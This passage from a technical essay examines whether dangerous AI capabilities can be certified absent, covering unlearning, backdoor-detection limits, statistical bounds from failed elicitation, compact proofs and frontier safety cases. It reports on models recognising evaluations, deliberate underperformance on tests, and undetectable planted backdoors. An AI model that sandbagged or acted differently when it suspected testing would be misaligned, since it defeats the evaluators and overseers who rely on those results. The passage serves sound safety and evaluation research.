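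One way to satisfy this requirement is never to train on the fact. If nothing in the training data reveals $Y$, the weights can't reveal it either, so brief fine-tuning on other facts can't uncover it. Deeb and Roger consider this impractical for unlearning because it requires filtering an enormous dataset and repeating all of pretraining.

Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an old one, could in principle offer a middle way. Suppose the old network has gone through unlearning and the new one starts from random weights. The new network can learn about $Y$ only through the outputs it imitates, so

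$$I(\text{new weights};\,Y) \le I(\text{outputs};\,Y).$$

A new network trained to imitate the old one's outputs would not acquire knowledge that the old one stores but never outputs. In the toy network with the switch, the outputs are all zero when $g = 0$, so a fresh network that imitates them learns nothing about the facts in $f$. The new network can't start as a copy of the old one, because a copy would contain the hidden facts. The outputs must also carry no information about the answer. If the unlearned model gives "1948" a probability of 0.2% and "1949" only 0.1%, a network that imitates these probabilities exactly can still learn which year is right.

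Neither approach stops someone from teaching the model the facts again. At best, either can make relearning as slow as learning would be for a model that never knew the facts. Such a model is the right baseline for a relearning test.

Skills are harder to remove than isolated facts, and their removal is harder to test. Deeb and Roger excluded skill-based questions from their hazardous question set because training on some of them can help a model answer others. For example, if a model that seems to have lost the ability to program improves on new problems after a little retraining, it may have had the ability all along, or it may have relearned it from the examples.

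## Whether a capability can be certified absent

When a model fails a test, we learn only that it didn't do something on that occasion. Auditors often want to know that it *can't*, which is a claim about every prompt anyone might try and every change anyone might make to the weights. A *certificate of absence* is a justified claim of this kind with explicit limits:

$$S(M_{\theta+\delta},\,x) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } \delta \in B.$$

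Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\delta$ is a change to them, and $S$ is the score on the test that defines the capability. The certificate has to specify the input set $X$, the modification budget $B$, and the maximum allowed score $\tau$.

Without limits on $X$ and $B$, the claim would be false for almost any model. Some prompts contain the answer, so the model only has to copy it. With an unlimited budget, someone could replace the weights with those of a more capable model. The threshold $\tau$ usually has to be above zero, because guessing sometimes succeeds.

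The right budget depends on who can change the weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, $B$ might contain only the fine-tuning that customers can buy. If anyone can download it, $B$ should cover whatever training a determined group could afford. Either way, there are too many inputs to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

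Work on outliers and ablation can lead to three different claims about a capability:

| Claim | Inputs it covers | Changes to the weights it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier was found | none | none |
| The capability fails after ablation | the ones tested | the deletion itself |
| The capability cannot be elicited | all of $X$ | all of $B$ |

Only the claim in the last row is a certificate, and only if it comes with $X$, $B$ and $\tau$. No claim implies the one below it.

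A model may still write code after an auditor deletes every outlier that seems to serve coding, by using learned directions too weak to produce an outlier. Ablating the remaining parts one at a time may not reveal which parts it uses either, because redundant parts can compensate for one another.

Even if the model fails every coding test after the deletion, someone may still be able to elicit the ability with inputs the auditor didn't try, such as requests in a rare programming language. Fine-tuning may also restore the ability. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to recover most of the facts that unlearning had apparently removed.

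Outliers aren't evidence that a particular capability is present either. A model never trained on code still has plenty of outliers from everything else it learned.

### Planted behaviours

Finding the right input is hardest when someone has hidden a behaviour on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some training methods, a person who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

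For these training methods, any efficient procedure that certifies networks by inspecting their weights must therefore approve networks with a planted behaviour about as often as honestly trained ones. A procedure that approved most honest networks and rejected most tampered ones could tell the two kinds apart, which contradicts the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing spectral methods for detecting such backdoors would fail.

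The proof covers two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, but not transformers. The planted behaviour is also simple. A slight change to an input flips the model's decision. A hidden skill such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) would need much more information in the weights, and the proof doesn't show that someone could hide that much.

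Many attackers control only part of the training data, which gives them less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. If a model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. These attackers therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

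However, the defender needs representative examples that trigger the behaviour. Kaneko's result helps someone who has already seen the backdoor at work reconstruct its rule. It doesn't show how to detect whether a backdoor exists, so it doesn't provide a way to certify an unfamiliar model as clean.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished weights. A trainer could prove that it ran an agreed algorithm with random numbers from a source it didn't control. This would suit a customer who only rents computing power. It would be much harder if the trainer also supplied the expertise, because the customer would have no agreed algorithm to check against.

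### What 300 failures show

Most evidence that a model lacks an ability comes from trying to elicit it and failing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5% when

$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no successes, the success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 straight failures only 4.9% of the time.

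A success rate of 1% may still be dangerous, because someone who can recognise a working answer and keep trying would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a success.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always solves a task or never does. The repeat attempts then add no information, and with only 30 independent results, the testers can rule out only that the model solves more than about 10% of such tasks.

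An upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to the input distribution and elicitation method used in the trials. If the testers used English prompts and gave the model no tools, 300 failures put no limit on its success rate in another language or with a code interpreter. The bound also doesn't apply to the model after fine-tuning.

Even realistic prompts may not be enough to show that a capability is absent if the model can tell that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model performs differently when it suspects a test, its failures in testing don't set an upper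 bound on its success rate in use.

### A proof for a very small transformer

Covering every input in a set requires either an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced both for tiny transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward part, a residual stream 32 numbers wide, and 8,320 parameters in total, about a millionth as many as Llama 3 8B. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points.

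There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running a model on all of them is feasible. But this number grows exponentially with input length. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about how the models work. The attention head gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

One shortcut is to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 12, 5, 40, 7, this means checking inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 5, 5, 40, 7. If the model answers 40 on all such inputs, it must also answer 40 on the original. Roughly, this works because attention takes an average, so a mixture of 12 and 5 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

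Even shorter proofs assume the worst about many cases at once instead of checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column is the number of inputs that the model could still get wrong, given the accuracy bound.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations | Inputs not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 13,000 (actual errors) |
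| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million | about 790,000 |
| Use the worst case for many combinations | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 5 million |

The three-number shortcut reduces computation about four-million-fold and loses less than five percentage points. The guarantee still covers the entire input distribution, which no sample of 300 trials could do.

These models also have a spectral outlier with a known function. Multiplying the query and key matrices by the token embeddings gives the part of the attention score that depends only on the numbers. The largest singular value of this product is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. The leading direction gives larger numbers higher scores. Some of the shorter proofs use only this direction and bound the error from leaving out the rest. These proofs tended to give tighter guarantees for models in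 which this direction was more dominant.

The outlier alone was not enough to prove a strong accuracy guarantee. In one version of the proof, bounding the remaining error using only singular values guaranteed 28.4% accuracy, while a tighter method guaranteed 67.5%. In some other versions, using only singular values gave a guarantee close to zero.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a kind of ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most harmful values they could have, rather than zeros or averages. These worst cases build up quickly. When the researchers simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A large model has many more matrices in which such errors could accumulate.

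The proofs guarantee that a model has an ability, but the same approach could in principle show that it lacks one, because the approach works with any score, including one that counts failures. The guarantee would still cover only average performance. If a proof showed that a model fails on at least 95.31% of these inputs, the model could succeed on the other 790,000. The guarantee would also apply only to the exact weights, so its modification budget would be zero.

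For now, compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations of how models work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as such a test, on the premise that a more faithful explanation should lead to a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

### Weight evidence in an inability argument

Nobody can yet prove such guarantees for a large language model, so developers have to combine weaker evidence. One established format is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

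An *inability argument* is a safety case whose central claim is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Developers divide this claim into specific red lines and provide evidence that the system doesn't cross them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, develops such an argument for cyberattacks:

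1. Identify the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm.
2. Derive test tasks that stand in for the abilities these would require.
3. Decide how to run the tests.
4. Connect the results to the claim that the model lacks the abilities.

An argument that a capability is absent fails if the tests don't bring out the model's full ability. Evidence from the weights could help most here, because a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance can spoil a test but doesn't change the singular values. An outlier that responds mainly to exploit code would also give testers something to ablate, strengthen or target with new prompts.

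Weights can even provide a strict bound when a developer compares a new model with one that it has already tested. If the new model's weights differ by $\Delta W$ in one layer, then for *every* input $x$ to that layer,

$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert \le s_1(\Delta W)\,\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value of the difference. Suppose this is 0.01 and $x$ consists of 4,096 numbers with a typical size of 1, so that its length is 64. The layer's output can then change by at most 0.64, whatever the prompt.

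Later layers can amplify the change. If each of 31 later blocks could at most double it, the bound would grow by a factor of about two billion. The same problem limits compact proofs. The comparison therefore gives a guarantee for one layer but usually not for the model's answers.

An unsuccessful search of the weights is stronger evidence that an ability is absent when such searches rarely miss real abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, that prompting would miss it 30% of the time, and that neither prompting nor a search of the weights gives false alarms. If prompting finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 3.2%. If a search of the weights would miss the ability 60% of the time, independently of prompting, and also finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.0%. But if the search misses every ability that prompting misses,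 the probability stays at 3.2%.

These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by training models with known hidden abilities, mixing them with ordinary models, and counting how often auditors miss the hidden abilities when they don't know what to look for. The outlier experiments by Staats, Dewage, Shihab and their colleagues can't provide this miss rate, because they measured damage to abilities the models were already known to have.

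Positive findings need less calibration than negative ones. If a search of the weights leads testers to an input that brings out the capability, that input disproves the claim that the model lacks it. Weight evidence is therefore best used to look for counterexamples. A failed search is also some evidence of absence if the method has a good record of finding hidden capabilities in models known to have them.

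### What developers' claims rest on

In practice, developers rely mostly on test results and comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, concludes that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't reach CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel ones. The model's evaluation results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

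According to the card, Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. External tests supported this assessment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

This evidence covers much more than a single benchmark, but it doesn't certify that a capability is absent. The evaluators chose the inputs, and the thresholds depend partly on judgements such as whether a model can stand in for scarce experts. In one evaluation, of simulated influence campaigns, the evaluators went beyond the released weights and tested a version with reduced safety training. This makes it less likely that refusals hid an ability, but it doesn't show what an outsider could achieve by fine-tuning the model.

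Developers often compare a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Relying on such a comparison is reasonable if the earlier assessment was right and the new model is no more capable. But if each new model is slightly better than the last, the improvements can add up to cross a threshold without any single step looking large.

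Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer in form to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Its listed limitations include that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. "Unlikely" is easier to defend than "unable" when the evidence has these gaps.

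Whether a model reaches a capability threshold can depend greatly on how the threshold is defined. One example is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but asks what result would have put it over. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished a bacteriophage task within 16 hours without the model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a cut-off set in advance, it is hard to say how close these results came to the threshold.

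The threshold for AI research is defined numerically, as a twofold acceleration of progress. METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. Although the estimate is below 2, the interval extends above 2, so a twofold acceleration can't be ruled out at that level of confidence.

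Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 itself didn't double the pace of its research. According to thezvi, the company disclosed in an investor filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold. The rule also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and the company based its decision on future models rather than on observations of current ones.
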